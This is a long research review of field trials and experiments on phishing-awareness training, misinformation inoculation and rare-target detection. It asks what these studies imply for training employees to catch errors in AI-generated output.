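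Besides being trained later, the delayed group got an email from the IT department, and their supervisors were supposed to make sure that they did the training within seven days. They may have read more of the material than people who could close a web page. If so, their good result would be evidence that the content helps. Or an email from IT may be a stronger reminder. Either way, feedback still seems to be useful after a delay. That is encouraging for AI checking, where a wrong output is often discovered only after someone has passed it on.

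The evidence on enforced training is weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. Employees in the warning groups had to take the training after failing twice, and they did not do significantly better afterwards than employees who had failed twice in the control group or the voluntary-training group. But only about 21 people in the warning-only group failed at least twice. Two of them failed all three emails, compared with ten of about 40 in the control group. These groups are too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and anyone whose second failure came on the last email wasn't tested again after the training.

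The reward, a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, neither increased reports nor reduced failures. Few of the interviewed employees had noticed the offer, and almost all said it would not influence them. Some saw reporting as part of their job. The researchers acknowledge that a larger reward could work better.

All of these results cover only six weeks. The researchers spaced the emails a few weeks apart to catch any reminder effect before it faded, because earlier work had found that the effects of phishing exercises last about 10 to 30 days. They suggest that trials with longer gaps may have found no benefit because the reminder had worn off by the next email. The Washington trial, which had a three-month gap, fits that explanation. If they are right, we can infer little from the Swiss results about how staff would behave half a year after their last reminder.

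### How much of the lesson people read

UC San Diego Health measured how long people spent on its training pages, which the Swiss company could not do. The four teaching groups there clicked on simulated emails 15,332 times over eight months, and each click opened a training page. Ho and colleagues found that over half of these sessions ended within 10 seconds and more than three quarters ended within a minute. Depending on the format, people closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, although the browser may have blocked the timer in some of these.

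People reached the end of the training and clicked a button to acknowledge it in only 24% of sessions. They did so in 33% of sessions with the generic static page, but in 16% of those with the generic interactive exercise, which required them to answer every question first. A more demanding lesson may be better for the people who finish it, but fewer people will finish it.

Ho and colleagues think it more likely that staff leave most training sessions unfinished because they see security as secondary to the task they are trying to get done. Boredom with repeated training does not seem to be the reason, since people completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones. Seeing security as secondary may also explain why embedded training looks so much better in laboratories, where volunteers have set time aside for it. In one laboratory study they cite, people spent 15 minutes on the training.

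Given these figures, the hospital's small average benefit can't tell an employer much about what the lessons would do for someone who studied them.

### Whether finishing the lesson helps

People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later phishing email than people who were shown one but didn't complete it (odds ratio 0.809, 95% confidence interval 0.730 to 0.896). That difference would lower a 12% failure rate to about 10%, and a 20% failure rate to about 17%.

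People chose whether to finish the exercise, and someone who patiently answers every question is probably also more careful with email and would have failed less often even without the exercise. Ho and colleagues argue that if this explained the result, people who finished a static page would also have done better later. They did not (odds ratio 1.059, 0.978 to 1.146), and people who finished several static pages did worse.

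That argument has some force, but a static page is easier to finish. A person only has to scroll down and press a button, so finishing one may reveal little about how careful they are. Twice as many people finished the generic static lesson as the generic interactive one, which supports this objection. But when lessons were based on the email the person had clicked, people finished about 24% of both versions, which does not support it. Still, learning looks less likely because neither completing more interactive lessons nor spending more time on them brought a clear further benefit.

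A better test would make randomly chosen people finish an interactive lesson. In a similar test, the American financial technology firm described earlier randomly assigned exercises to some of its staff, who did no better than colleagues who had only lectures. The comparison isn't exact, because the exercises came before any mistake rather than straight after one. But the result suggests that much of the 19% reflects the kind of people who finish lessons, so making everyone finish would probably have a smaller effect.

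### Behaviour a month after a single lesson

The best evidence that a short lesson can change behaviour for longer than a few days comes from *PhishGuru* (Kumaraguru, 2009), a doctoral thesis about a system that teaches people with a short comic strip when they click on a simulated phishing email. Kumaraguru tested it on 515 students, faculty and staff at Carnegie Mellon University, using their ordinary inboxes. A third of them got no training, a third got a comic strip if they clicked on the first day, and a third had that same chance on the first day and again on day 14. Over four weeks everyone received seven simulated phishing emails, in varying order so that no day had easier emails than another.

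Among people who had clicked on the first day, 54.4% of the control group clicked again on day 28, compared with 27.0% of those who had been offered one lesson. This 27-point gap is far larger than anything in the hospital trial, and there was no sign of it fading. Among everyone in each group, including people who never saw a lesson, the gap was about 16 points on day 2 and 20 on day 28.

The effect may be smaller in an ordinary workplace, for several reasons. Only 515 of the 21,351 people invited volunteered for the study, which was about protecting the university from identity theft, and they were probably more willing than most to read a comic strip about phishing. People in the control group who clicked saw a convincing login page, and the site thanked them if they entered a password, so they got no hint that anything was wrong. The 27 points therefore include the effect of finding out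 that one has been caught, which people in both groups of the Washington trial did. A new phishing email also arrived every week or so, and each one that a participant recognised may have served as another reminder.

Some of the gap may not come from seeing the lesson. The published percentages imply that, among people who had not clicked on the first day, about 33% of the control group clicked on day 28, compared with about 20% of the one-lesson group. None of these people had seen the comic strip. The difference could be chance, or participants may have talked to one another. In an earlier trial at a Portuguese company, Kumaraguru found that 50 employees had clicked through to the training material but people had downloaded it 95 times, and he suspected that they were showing it to colleagues.

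Unlike most phishing trials, this one also measured how people responded to genuine email. The university's security office sent everyone three real messages asking them to log in. On day 28, 32% of the people who had been offered one lesson clicked on the genuine message, compared with 39% of the control group. The difference was not significant, but the groups were too small to rule out that the lesson made people somewhat more suspicious of genuine email. Clicks on phishing fell by much more than clicks on genuine email, as one would expect if the lesson had helped people tell the two apart and not just made them more suspicious of all email.

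A second lesson may have helped people who kept clicking. Among those who clicked on both day 0 and day 14, 31.4% of the group with one lesson gave their password to a fake site on day 28, compared with 14.7% of the group with two. Kumaraguru reports the difference as significant, but the percentages correspond to only about 35 people in each group. With groups that small, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

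### Knowledge after four to twelve months

Studies that follow people for longer have mostly used quizzes. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) studied a German state surveying office that required its roughly 2,200 employees to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. They analysed the answers of 409 employees who volunteered for a test. Each person sorted 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing, into phishing and legitimate. Different people took the test at each stage of the main comparison, so nobody could improve by having seen the questions before.

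Average sensitivity (d′) was 1.11 before the tutorial and 2.13 immediately after it. After four months it had fallen to 1.60, which was still significantly better than before the tutorial, but at six and eight months the improvement was no longer significant. The response threshold did not change significantly over this period, so people had learned to tell phishing from legitimate emails and then gradually lost the skill.

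The results fit a steady decline at least as well as a sudden loss between the fourth and sixth months, so "gone after six months" is slightly misleading. The groups had only about 35 to 70 people each, so a gain had to be around 0.45 to count as significant. By four months the gain had fallen from 1.02 to 0.49, which only just qualified. If it kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, about 0.34 would be left at six months, which would probably not be significant, and about 0.11 after a year.

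At six months, the researchers gave each of four other groups a different refresher and tested them immediately afterwards. A full text, a video and a set of interactive examples covered the same material as the tutorial in about eight minutes or less. A short text gave only the advice on detecting phishing. Sensitivity was 1.61 after the full text, 1.80 after the video and 1.73 after the interactive examples. All three scores were significantly better than before the tutorial, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The short text did not produce a significant improvement. The full text and the interactive examples also seem to have lowered people's threshold for flagging an email, which would make them flag more genuine emails too.

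Six months after the refreshers, Reinheimer and colleagues found that the video and interactive groups were still doing better than staff had before the tutorial, and they recommend both formats. Their statistics show the same for the full text, but they leave it out of their conclusion. Each group had only 12 to 17 people, who had chosen to take the test twice. Average scores for the full text and interactive examples were higher than straight after the refresher, probably more because of who came back than because of memory.

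In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues tested people after five months to try to narrow down when the benefit disappears. They adapted the German tutorial into an online course for university students, who had to pass exercises after each of its 12 chapters to continue. The students detected 63% of phishing emails before the course, 90% straight after it and 85% five months later. Their sensitivity rose from 1.28 to 2.66 and then fell to 2.47, so they kept most of their gain.

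This is a better result than the surveying office got, and the compulsory exercises may be part of the reason. But it comes from 16 paid students, with no comparison group, who saw the same screenshots all three times. Thirty others started the study but dropped out or could not be matched across the tests. The students wrongly flagged about 20% of genuine emails before the course and only about 6% in the final test, so the figures don't seem to support the researchers' claim that the students were drifting back towards overcaution after five months.

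Some skills lasted longer than others. After five months the students still caught every phishing email whose link went to an obviously unrelated domain. For domains that differed from the real one by a letter or two, such as "arnazon" for "amazon", detection rose from 46% to 71% after the course and then fell to 42%. This is only a hint, since there were 16 students and three such emails, but it is worrying for AI checking because a wrong output may differ from the right one by a single digit.

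Other quiz studies give different estimates. Ho and colleagues cite work by Zhang in which the benefit of a single session was gone after one month. A three-hour tutorial, an online course with exercises and a single short session involve very different amounts of teaching, so there is no reason to expect their effects to last equally long.

### Why a quiz and an inbox give different answers

The Swiss trial suggests that the content of training hardly matters, whereas in the German quizzes a full refresher worked and a short one did not. These results are compatible because the tests were different. Reinheimer and colleagues and Berens and colleagues told people to look for phishing and showed them the address behind any link. Everyone was paying attention, so the score depended mainly on what they knew. In the trials by Lain, Ho and Kumaraguru, the emails arrived in people's own inboxes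 among their other email, and someone who knew all the rules could still fail by not thinking of them.

A quiz therefore measures the most that someone can do after training. Reinheimer and colleagues describe their test as a best case, yet staff correctly identified only 80% of phishing emails straight after several hours of teaching. An employee who passes the quiz may do much worse on a busy afternoon. This difference between what people can do and what they usually do helps explain why the Leiden meta-analysis found larger effects on knowledge and attitudes than on behaviour.

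None of these studies measured both quiz knowledge and behavior at work in the same people over several months, so employers can't tell from them whether knowledge that lasts still changes what staff do. The hospital's annual course had no visible benefit, which is discouraging.

Luo's *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* compared three schedules for embedded training in an eight-month field experiment with more than 8,000 employees. It found that gradually widening the gaps between sessions worked best for long-term retention. Tóth and colleagues studied a year-long European programme but did not follow staff after it stopped, so their results can't show how much of the fall in failures depended on repetition.

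### What this predicts for a course on AI errors

If staff miss AI errors mainly because their attention slips, a yearly course will probably do little for most of the year. In the phishing trials, reminders worked over a few weeks, so an employer would need to repeat them every few weeks. The reminders could be short, and telling someone the next day about an error they missed might work as well as telling them at once. But the Swiss trial did not vary how often reminders came, so its results don't show when staff would start to ignore them.

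If staff miss errors because they don't know what to look for, they first need to go through the training material. A link to a guide on the model's typical mistakes won't help much if people close it within 10 seconds. The employer would have to set aside working time, include exercises that people can't skip, and test staff again after about four months on both subtle and obvious errors. Knowledge would probably help more with AI errors than it did with phishing at the Swiss company, because many people who use AI at work have never been shown how it tends to go wrong.

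An employer can find out which problem it has before paying for a course. It could give staff a set of real outputs, tell them some are wrong, and allow enough time to check them all. If they catch the kinds of error they let through in normal work, they need reminders, or fewer outputs to check per hour. If they miss the errors even when looking for them, reminders won't help much, but teaching might.

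## When training makes people worse

The worst outcome described so far is a course that changes nothing, but a few studies suggest that training can also do harm. Trained staff may click on more phishing emails than untrained staff, or they may click on fewer only because they have become suspicious of all email. Researchers have offered several explanations, but they have usually tested these less well than they have measured the harm. The explanation matters because an employer can rewrite a training page that misleads people, but rewriting it won't help if failing a harmless test makes them careless.

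### More failures after a training page

*Phishing in Organizations* reports the largest trial in which trained staff did worse. Lain and colleagues ran it before their trial of lessons and warnings. From July 2019 to October 2020, a company with more than 56,000 employees sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen staff, who ranged from accountants to shop and logistics workers. Employees failed if they took a dangerous action, such as entering a password on a fake page or enabling macros (small programs that run inside a document).

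After a failure, a randomly chosen half of the staff saw a training page. It told them they had failed a company exercise, pointed out the email's suspicious features, and offered tips, a video and quizzes. They could close it at any time. The other half saw no page, and nobody told them the email had been a test.

| | Offered the training page | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,593 | 3,087 |
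| Dangerous actions | 2,730 | 2,155 |
| People who clicked on two or more emails | 801 | 647 |

Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the click rate was about 6.1% for staff in the training group and about 5.2% for the others. The rates of dangerous actions were about 4.6% and 3.7%. Both gaps are under one percentage point, but they are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both).

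The size of the gap is puzzling, though. People saw the page only after failing once, so it can't have caused anyone's first failure. If it caused the whole gap, all 575 extra dangerous actions should be repeat failures. But the whole trial had only 1,138 repeat failures, since 3,747 people took 4,885 dangerous actions. If the same number of people in each half failed at least once, about 857 of the repeat failures were in the trained half and 281 in the untrained half. A web page seems unlikely to have tripled repeat failures, especially as the number of people who clicked on two or more emails was only about a quarter higher in the trained half. If instead more people in the trained half failed at least once, something other than training was partly responsible for the gap. The trial gives no sign that the page helped, but it is weaker evidence of harm than the p-values suggest.

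Lain and colleagues suggest the page gave people a false sense of security. After the trial they sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and got 151 complete answers. Among those who remembered seeing the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% chose the statement "the company is protecting me from bad emails". Some may have thought the page had just saved them from a real attack. Others may have trusted the company's technical defences too much.

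This is plausible but untested. The percentages come from fewer than 151 people, and because the answers were anonymous, nobody could check whether the people who felt safe were the ones who later clicked. Untrained staff may have trusted the company's defences just as much. Another possible explanation is that trained staff learned that failing led to nothing worse than a web page, while untrained staff who entered a password got no such reassurance.

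The researchers limit their conclusion to this way of delivering training and did not test mandatory training. Even voluntary pages don't consistently do harm. At UC San Diego Health and in the later trial by Lain and colleagues, people offered a page they could close did somewhat better than people who got nothing. The later trial's emails came a few weeks apart, while most of the earlier trial's emails came about two months apart on average. If the page acts as a reminder that wears off, the longer gaps could explain why the earlier page brought no benefit, but not why it did harm.

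### Staff who completed several static pages

Ho and colleagues think the type of page may be part of the answer, because the page in the earlier trial resembled their own static pages. At UC San Diego Health, each additional static page someone had completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing a later simulated email (95% confidence interval 11.0% to 26.6%). For someone with a 12% chance of failing, that would mean a chance of about 14% with one more completed page and 16% with two more. The odds were also 4.6% higher for every extra 30 seconds spent on static pages.

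Ho and colleagues acknowledge that selection could produce this result. A person has to click on three simulated emails to complete three training pages, so the people who complete the most pages are those who keep falling for phishing. The researchers' model adjusts for the number of earlier failures, which should remove part of the problem. They also point out that people who completed several interactive lessons had failed repeatedly too, but did not do worse later (odds ratio 0.934, 0.856 to 1.020). They take this to suggest that something about static pages may be harmful.

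But the people who finish interactive lessons probably differ from those who finish static pages, since interactive lessons take more effort. Someone who dutifully presses the button at the bottom of every static page may also tend to do what an email asks.

The hospital's random assignment offers a better test of whether static pages do serious harm. Staff assigned to them failed less often on average than the control group, and the group with the generic static page had a lower failure rate than the control group on nine of the ten emails. These results show no sign of harm to the workforce as a whole, but few people completed several pages, so the average could hide harm to those few.

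Ho and colleagues also describe Back and Guerette's study of 2,000 employees at a US research university, in which people who had completed awareness training were more likely to click than people who had not. Back and Guerette warned that they had not truly randomised who took the course, so selection is again a plausible explanation. They also warned that up to six months may have passed between the course and the test email.

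### Whether failing without consequences makes people bolder

Clicking on a simulated phishing email might teach an employee the wrong lesson, because a friendly page appears and nothing bad happens. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari and colleagues call this emboldening and look for it in the records of a large research university. The university sent 17 simulated phishing emails to its faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020. The records cover 19,341 people, who received an average of about ten of the emails each.

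People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. This difference doesn't show that clicking changes anyone's behavior. Suppose one employee handles invoices and clicks on one email in three, while a colleague clicks on one in twenty. The first employee's record will contain many clicks followed by further clicks, even if no click affects what she does next.

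To account for such lasting differences, the researchers estimated how prone each person was to clicking, based on their response to their first email, their job and department, and the mix of emails they had received. They then compared people with similar estimates.

A person's recent history creates another difficulty. Someone who has already clicked twice has also seen two training pages, which may affect what they do with the next two emails. Hydari and colleagues accounted for this by giving less weight to a click the more likely the person's record made it. After weighting, people who clicked and people who did not had similar histories on average.

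| What the estimate allows for | Rise in the chance of clicking on the next email after a click |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 points |
| Recent history only | 9.8 points |
| Lasting differences only | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

Allowing for both lasting differences and recent history leaves a larger effect than allowing for lasting differences alone, probably because the combined estimate comes from a simpler model that misses some of those differences. The researchers used the simpler model because the weights don't work with the usual software for the model that produced the 1.4. They therefore treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the likely limits of the true effect. It is probably nearer to 1.4, because allowing for recent history alone lowered the estimate. On their figures, 85% to 90% of the apparent effect of a click may just reflect existing differences between people who click and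 people who don't.

The choice of method can reverse the result. When the researchers compared each employee only with that employee's own average, a click seemed to lower the chance of clicking next time by 8.8 percentage points. They reject this figure as a known distortion in short records. Each person received only about ten emails, so a single click noticeably raises that person's average, and the next email tends to look better than it was by comparison. A security department running the same analysis on its own records could easily mistake this distortion for evidence that its training was working.

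Every click at the university also brought up a training page, so the estimates measure the combined effect of clicking and being trained. The page may have done harm, had no effect, or partly offset a larger harm from the click itself, and the data don't show which.

The remaining effect may have causes other than emboldening. After a click, people were also 0.8 points more likely to report the next email. Carelessness alone would be unlikely to cause that, but it would make sense if a click shows that someone is currently reading their email, since a professor on leave, for example, neither clicks nor reports. The effect was 4.1 points when the next email used none of the same persuasion tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to curiosity, and 11.1 points when it used exactly the same ones. Hydari and colleagues take this as evidence that a click strengthens a habit of responding to particular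 tactics, but it could equally mean that some people have always been vulnerable to urgent emails and others to ones that appeal to curiosity.

The most useful finding for employers, if it holds up, is that the effect depended on the design of the page. The estimates below come from the model that allows for both lasting differences and recent history, so they may all be somewhat high. When the page had none of the four features studied, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 points. The rise was only 1.3 points when the page used emotional framing, which draws attention to the feelings and mental shortcuts that the email exploited. When the page also clearly asked people to report suspicious emails, the rise was 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Marking the suspicious features on a copy of the email seemed to make the effect slightly worse.

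The university did not assign these designs at random. Each campaign had one email and one page, so an apparent effect of the page may be due to the email. Emotional framing appeared only with emails that appealed to curiosity, and people who clicked on those were less likely to click again anyway. Emotional framing still looked better among the curiosity emails alone, but that comparison depends on a handful of campaigns. There is better evidence that marking an email's suspicious features does no harm. The page in the Washington trial marked them, as did one of the formats at UC San Diego Health, and in both trials staff randomly assigned to see the markings did no worse.

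People who spent between 20 and 290 seconds on the training page were somewhat more likely to click next time than people who left within 10 seconds or let the page time out. A click raised the chance of another by 8.0 points in the first group and 6.9 in the second. Hydari and colleagues suggest that spending time on a pleasant page reinforces the feeling that clicking is safe. But people chose how long to stay, as they did with the static pages at the hospital, and those who read a training page to the end may also read and respond to most of their email.

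A proper test of emboldening would compare people who face a consequence for clicking with people who don't, and ask both groups how risky clicking feels. The researchers did neither, but say that organisations with real penalties would provide a valuable contrast.

### Becoming suspicious of everything

Training can also lower the failure rate but leave staff worse at their jobs, if it only makes them more suspicious of all messages, including legitimate ones. Few phishing studies have checked for this, and the results from those that did, such as Kumaraguru's trial at Carnegie Mellon and the quizzes at the German surveying office, are mixed.

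In *Phishing in Organizations*, 49% of the 7,191 real emails that staff reported were harmless. Lain and colleagues do not say whether trained staff reported more of these harmless emails, so the field data don't show whether training increases false alarms.

Two findings suggest how training could lower the threshold. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing susceptibility, describes an experiment by Canfield and colleagues in which people who expected worse consequences from phishing treated more emails as phishing, which made them less likely to fall for an attack but also led to more false alarms. *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports laboratory experiments in which increasing the share of phishing emails during training affected how readily people called an email phishing. A course that frightens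 people, or shows them little except bad examples, could therefore change their threshold whatever else it teaches.

Much more evidence comes from training people to spot false news. The best-known example is *Bad News*, an online game in which players try to win followers by spreading misinformation. They learn techniques such as impersonating someone or inventing a conspiracy, which the designers hope they will recognise later. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game, and researchers took this as a sign that it worked.

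Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis to reanalyse five of these studies, which covered *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated each headline on a scale, and the researchers treated each point on that scale as a possible threshold for believing a headline. For each threshold, they calculated the share of true headlines and the share of false headlines that people would have believed. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity regardless of where people set their threshold. Unlike the d′ used earlier, this method does not assume that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width.

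Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that when the true and false headlines were comparable, players were more likely to call any headline false after the games, but no better at telling true from false.

A separate group then tested this with new data. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four parallel experiments by student teams at the University of Victoria. In total, 353 participants rated 24 false and 8 true tweets, played either *Bad News* or Tetris, and rated the same tweets again. After *Bad News*, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. Tetris players showed no comparable fall. One team found a slightly larger fall for false tweets than for true ones, but the combined data showed no gain in sensitivity. A further statistical test favoured "no effect on sensitivity" over "some effect" by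 about eight to one.

The most impressive result for *Bad News* came from a study of 1,002 people in India, whose sensitivity clearly improved. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Sensitivity did not improve significantly. Overall, people did not become significantly more suspicious either, so the experiment is evidence against a benefit but not of harm. It was also too small to detect a very slight improvement.

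The main reply comes from researchers who support this kind of training. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments, some using games and others short videos, with 37,025 participants in total. They found that both formats improved sensitivity and that people did not become more suspicious overall.

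This is far more data than the critics have, but Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, so combining them won't remove any flaw they share. His example is false headlines with clear but unrealistic signs of being false, which people could learn to spot without getting any better at judging real news. He doesn't know of such a flaw, and the analysis moved him somewhat towards thinking that the training works. His view seems fair. The training can probably improve sensitivity under some conditions, but employers can't assume that it will.

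Other kinds of training have had the same side effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of accurate information. Media literacy tips are much like the advice in a typical course on AI errors, so this result may be more relevant to employers than the results for games.

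Some of the extra suspicion may come from the design of the tests. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that people may become more sceptical when a study shows them more false items than true ones. Three quarters of the tweets in the Victoria experiments were false, and even Tetris players were slightly more suspicious the second time. But *Bad News* players saw the same mix and became much more suspicious than Tetris players, so the mix can't explain the whole effect.

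Practice with feedback may help. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises in which players judged items and learned whether they were right. Seabrooke and colleagues summarize one of the experiments, which had 2,558 participants. People who only played the game *Bad News* became more suspicious of all headlines, by 0.35 standard deviations, and did not get significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. With the exercises, suspicion rose by 0.16 and people got slightly better at telling the headlines apart, by 0.06. People can learn from this kind of feedback that they wrongly rejected something true, which a phishing simulation almost never shows them.

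### Stress and resentment from punishment

If staff become bolder because failing has no consequences, punishment seems an obvious remedy. Hydari and colleagues report that the university's security team wanted stiffer penalties for people who kept clicking. Many employers already penalise security mistakes. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, surveyed how organisations deal with such mistakes of all kinds, including phishing, and found that 63% informed the employee's line manager, 42% had used disciplinary measures, 32% reduced the employee's access to systems, and 15% named and shamed people.

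CREST's researchers also ran a laboratory experiment on what should happen after someone clicks on a simulated phishing email. Some participants got a brief training message, some had to take a mandatory course, and some lost part of their payment. All three improved behaviour compared with a control group. But participants saw the mandatory course and the loss of payment as relatively unfair, and both seemed to increase anxiety. The mandatory course also reduced productivity in the short term. The brief message had none of these drawbacks, and the researchers concluded it was the best option.

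The experiment shows that punishment can make people feel worse, but it doesn't show that punishment makes them worse at spotting phishing. CREST's summary gives no effect sizes or number of participants, so it is hard to judge how much anxiety the penalties caused or whether the brief message worked as well as the harsher measures. A disciplinary warning at work could also be far more stressful than losing part of a payment in a laboratory.

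The greater risk to an employer is probably that staff will hide their mistakes. CREST argues that people who fear punishment will report an attack slowly or not at all, which seems right, although its experiment did not measure this. The same concern applies to AI errors. A worker who notices a day later that she approved a wrong output is often the only person who can fix it quickly, and she has less reason to speak up if the mistake will count against her.

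Employees do not always resent simulations. Ho and colleagues cite interview studies in which employees who had recently received simulated phishing emails viewed them favourably, as a chance to learn and stay alert. Other studies they cite found more stress, less confidence, and fatigue from too many warnings. Reactions also depend on the content of the test. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* had planned a ninth email imitating a fraudster who poses as the chief executive, but cancelled it because it confused staff.

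Employers may not need punishment to get the benefit of a warning. If the warning emails in the later trial by Lain and colleagues worked mainly as reminders, a neutral note would work as well without making staff anxious.

### Which kinds of harm have the best evidence

The best-supported risk is that training makes people suspicious of everything. Separate research groups have found this effect in randomised experiments that measured responses to true items as well as false ones. The analysis by Simchon and colleagues casts doubt on how common the effect is but does not rule it out. The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly all the participants were rating news on a screen, not checking work.

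*Phishing in Organizations* provides the only evidence from a large randomised workplace trial that training increased failures, but its totals are hard to explain and two later trials found small benefits. The evidence that a false sense of security caused the extra failures is much weaker, because it consists of at most a few dozen survey answers.

There is fairly good evidence that punishment causes anxiety and a sense of unfairness, but little that it makes people miss more phishing. The evidence that training emboldens people is weaker because it comes from one university's records, where the effect may be as small as 1.4 points and no one tested the cause. The evidence that static pages do harm is the weakest, since the hospital's own randomised comparison suggests the opposite.

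## How checking AI output differs from checking email

Phishing training has mostly lowered failure rates by a percentage point or two, and what people learn from it tends to fade. Whether a course on AI errors would do better depends on how the two tasks differ. In the table, "too gloomy" means training should work better for AI output than the phishing trials suggest, and "too hopeful" means it should work worse.

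| Feature | Phishing email | AI output | The phishing record is |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often bad items occur | Very rarely | Depends on the task and the model | Too gloomy if errors are common |
| Surface cues | Often an odd address or link | Often none | Too hopeful |
| Designed deception | Yes | No | Too gloomy |
| Cost of a check | Seconds, and ignoring the email is usually safe | Minutes or hours, and accepting is the easy option | Too hopeful |
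| Whether the worker can find out the truth | Usually | Sometimes | Too hopeful where no source settles the matter |
| When a miss comes to light | At once, in a simulation with a training page | Late or never | Too hopeful |
| Whether checking is part of the job | Rarely | Depends on the employer | Too gloomy if it is |

These judgements rest partly on experiments and partly on reasoning about the tasks, so some are firmer than others.

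### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes a similar experiment in which 20 young adults looked for a tool in pictures of up to 18 objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

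| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

People who could not correct themselves missed a larger share of the tools as tools became rarer, but they also gave fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity (d′) works out to about 3.7 in all three rows, so rarity made them less willing to report a tool without making them worse at telling the pictures apart.

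Fleck and Mitroff argue that many of the misses were slips, in which people noticed the tool just after pressing the key for "no tool". In the group that could make corrections, the miss rate for the rarest tools was 27% before corrections and 10% after them. They conclude that rarity has no effect on errors when people can correct their answers. But the miss rate after corrections still rose from 4% to 10% as the tools became rarer, and groups of ten people are too small to establish that rarity had no effect. Their participants took less than three seconds per picture. A clerk comparing an invoice with a purchase order works more slowly, so slips probably explain fewer of her misses.

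The shift in threshold has much broader support. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, rarity raised the threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1) and did not significantly change sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ detectably from novices, so experience doesn't seem to protect people from the shift.

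Most training courses teach people what bad items look like, which should improve their sensitivity, or ability to tell bad items from good ones. If people miss errors because rarity raises their threshold for flagging them, these courses don't address the cause.

Laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect for office work, though. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger by about one standard deviation when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. People who check AI output seldom get feedback on each item. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the effect reversed, and they began to count milder cases as bad when bad items became scarce. Checking a summary involves both searching for errors and deciding what counts as one,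 so it is hard to predict whether a checker without feedback would become more or less willing to flag errors as they became rarer.

Email seems to follow the usual pattern. In *Hacking The Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock gave each participant 300 messages to handle in a simulated clerical job, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a roughly logarithmic curve, meaning that each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The experiment was small, with 33 students taking part according to *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky. Each participant in the 1% group faced three attacks, so if the three groups were equal in size, the result for that rate is based on about 33 attacks in total.

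As filters stop more attacks, staff get worse at catching the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". The same should happen as AI models improve, but fewer errors would get through overall. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, and the share of errors that checkers miss rises from 19% to 31%, as it did for Fleck and Mitroff's participants. Out of 1,000 outputs, the number of missed errors would fall from 19 to about six.

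How often each kind of error occurs may matter as well as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had also had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so a change in their threshold for reporting an item may not explain the whole difference. An AI system that is wrong in 2% of cases might mix up two customers with similar names only once in several thousand cases. Checkers could become good at catching the system's common mistakes and still miss that one.

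The rate of AI errors depends on the work. Tests of a model on its own can be a poor guide, because the person using it also affects the result. In a randomised study of 1,298 people by Bean and colleagues, three language models tested alone identified a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The models are old now, but the gap is a reason for an employer to measure the error rate in its own work by having someone carefully check a random sample of finished outputs. If 10 out of 500 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%.

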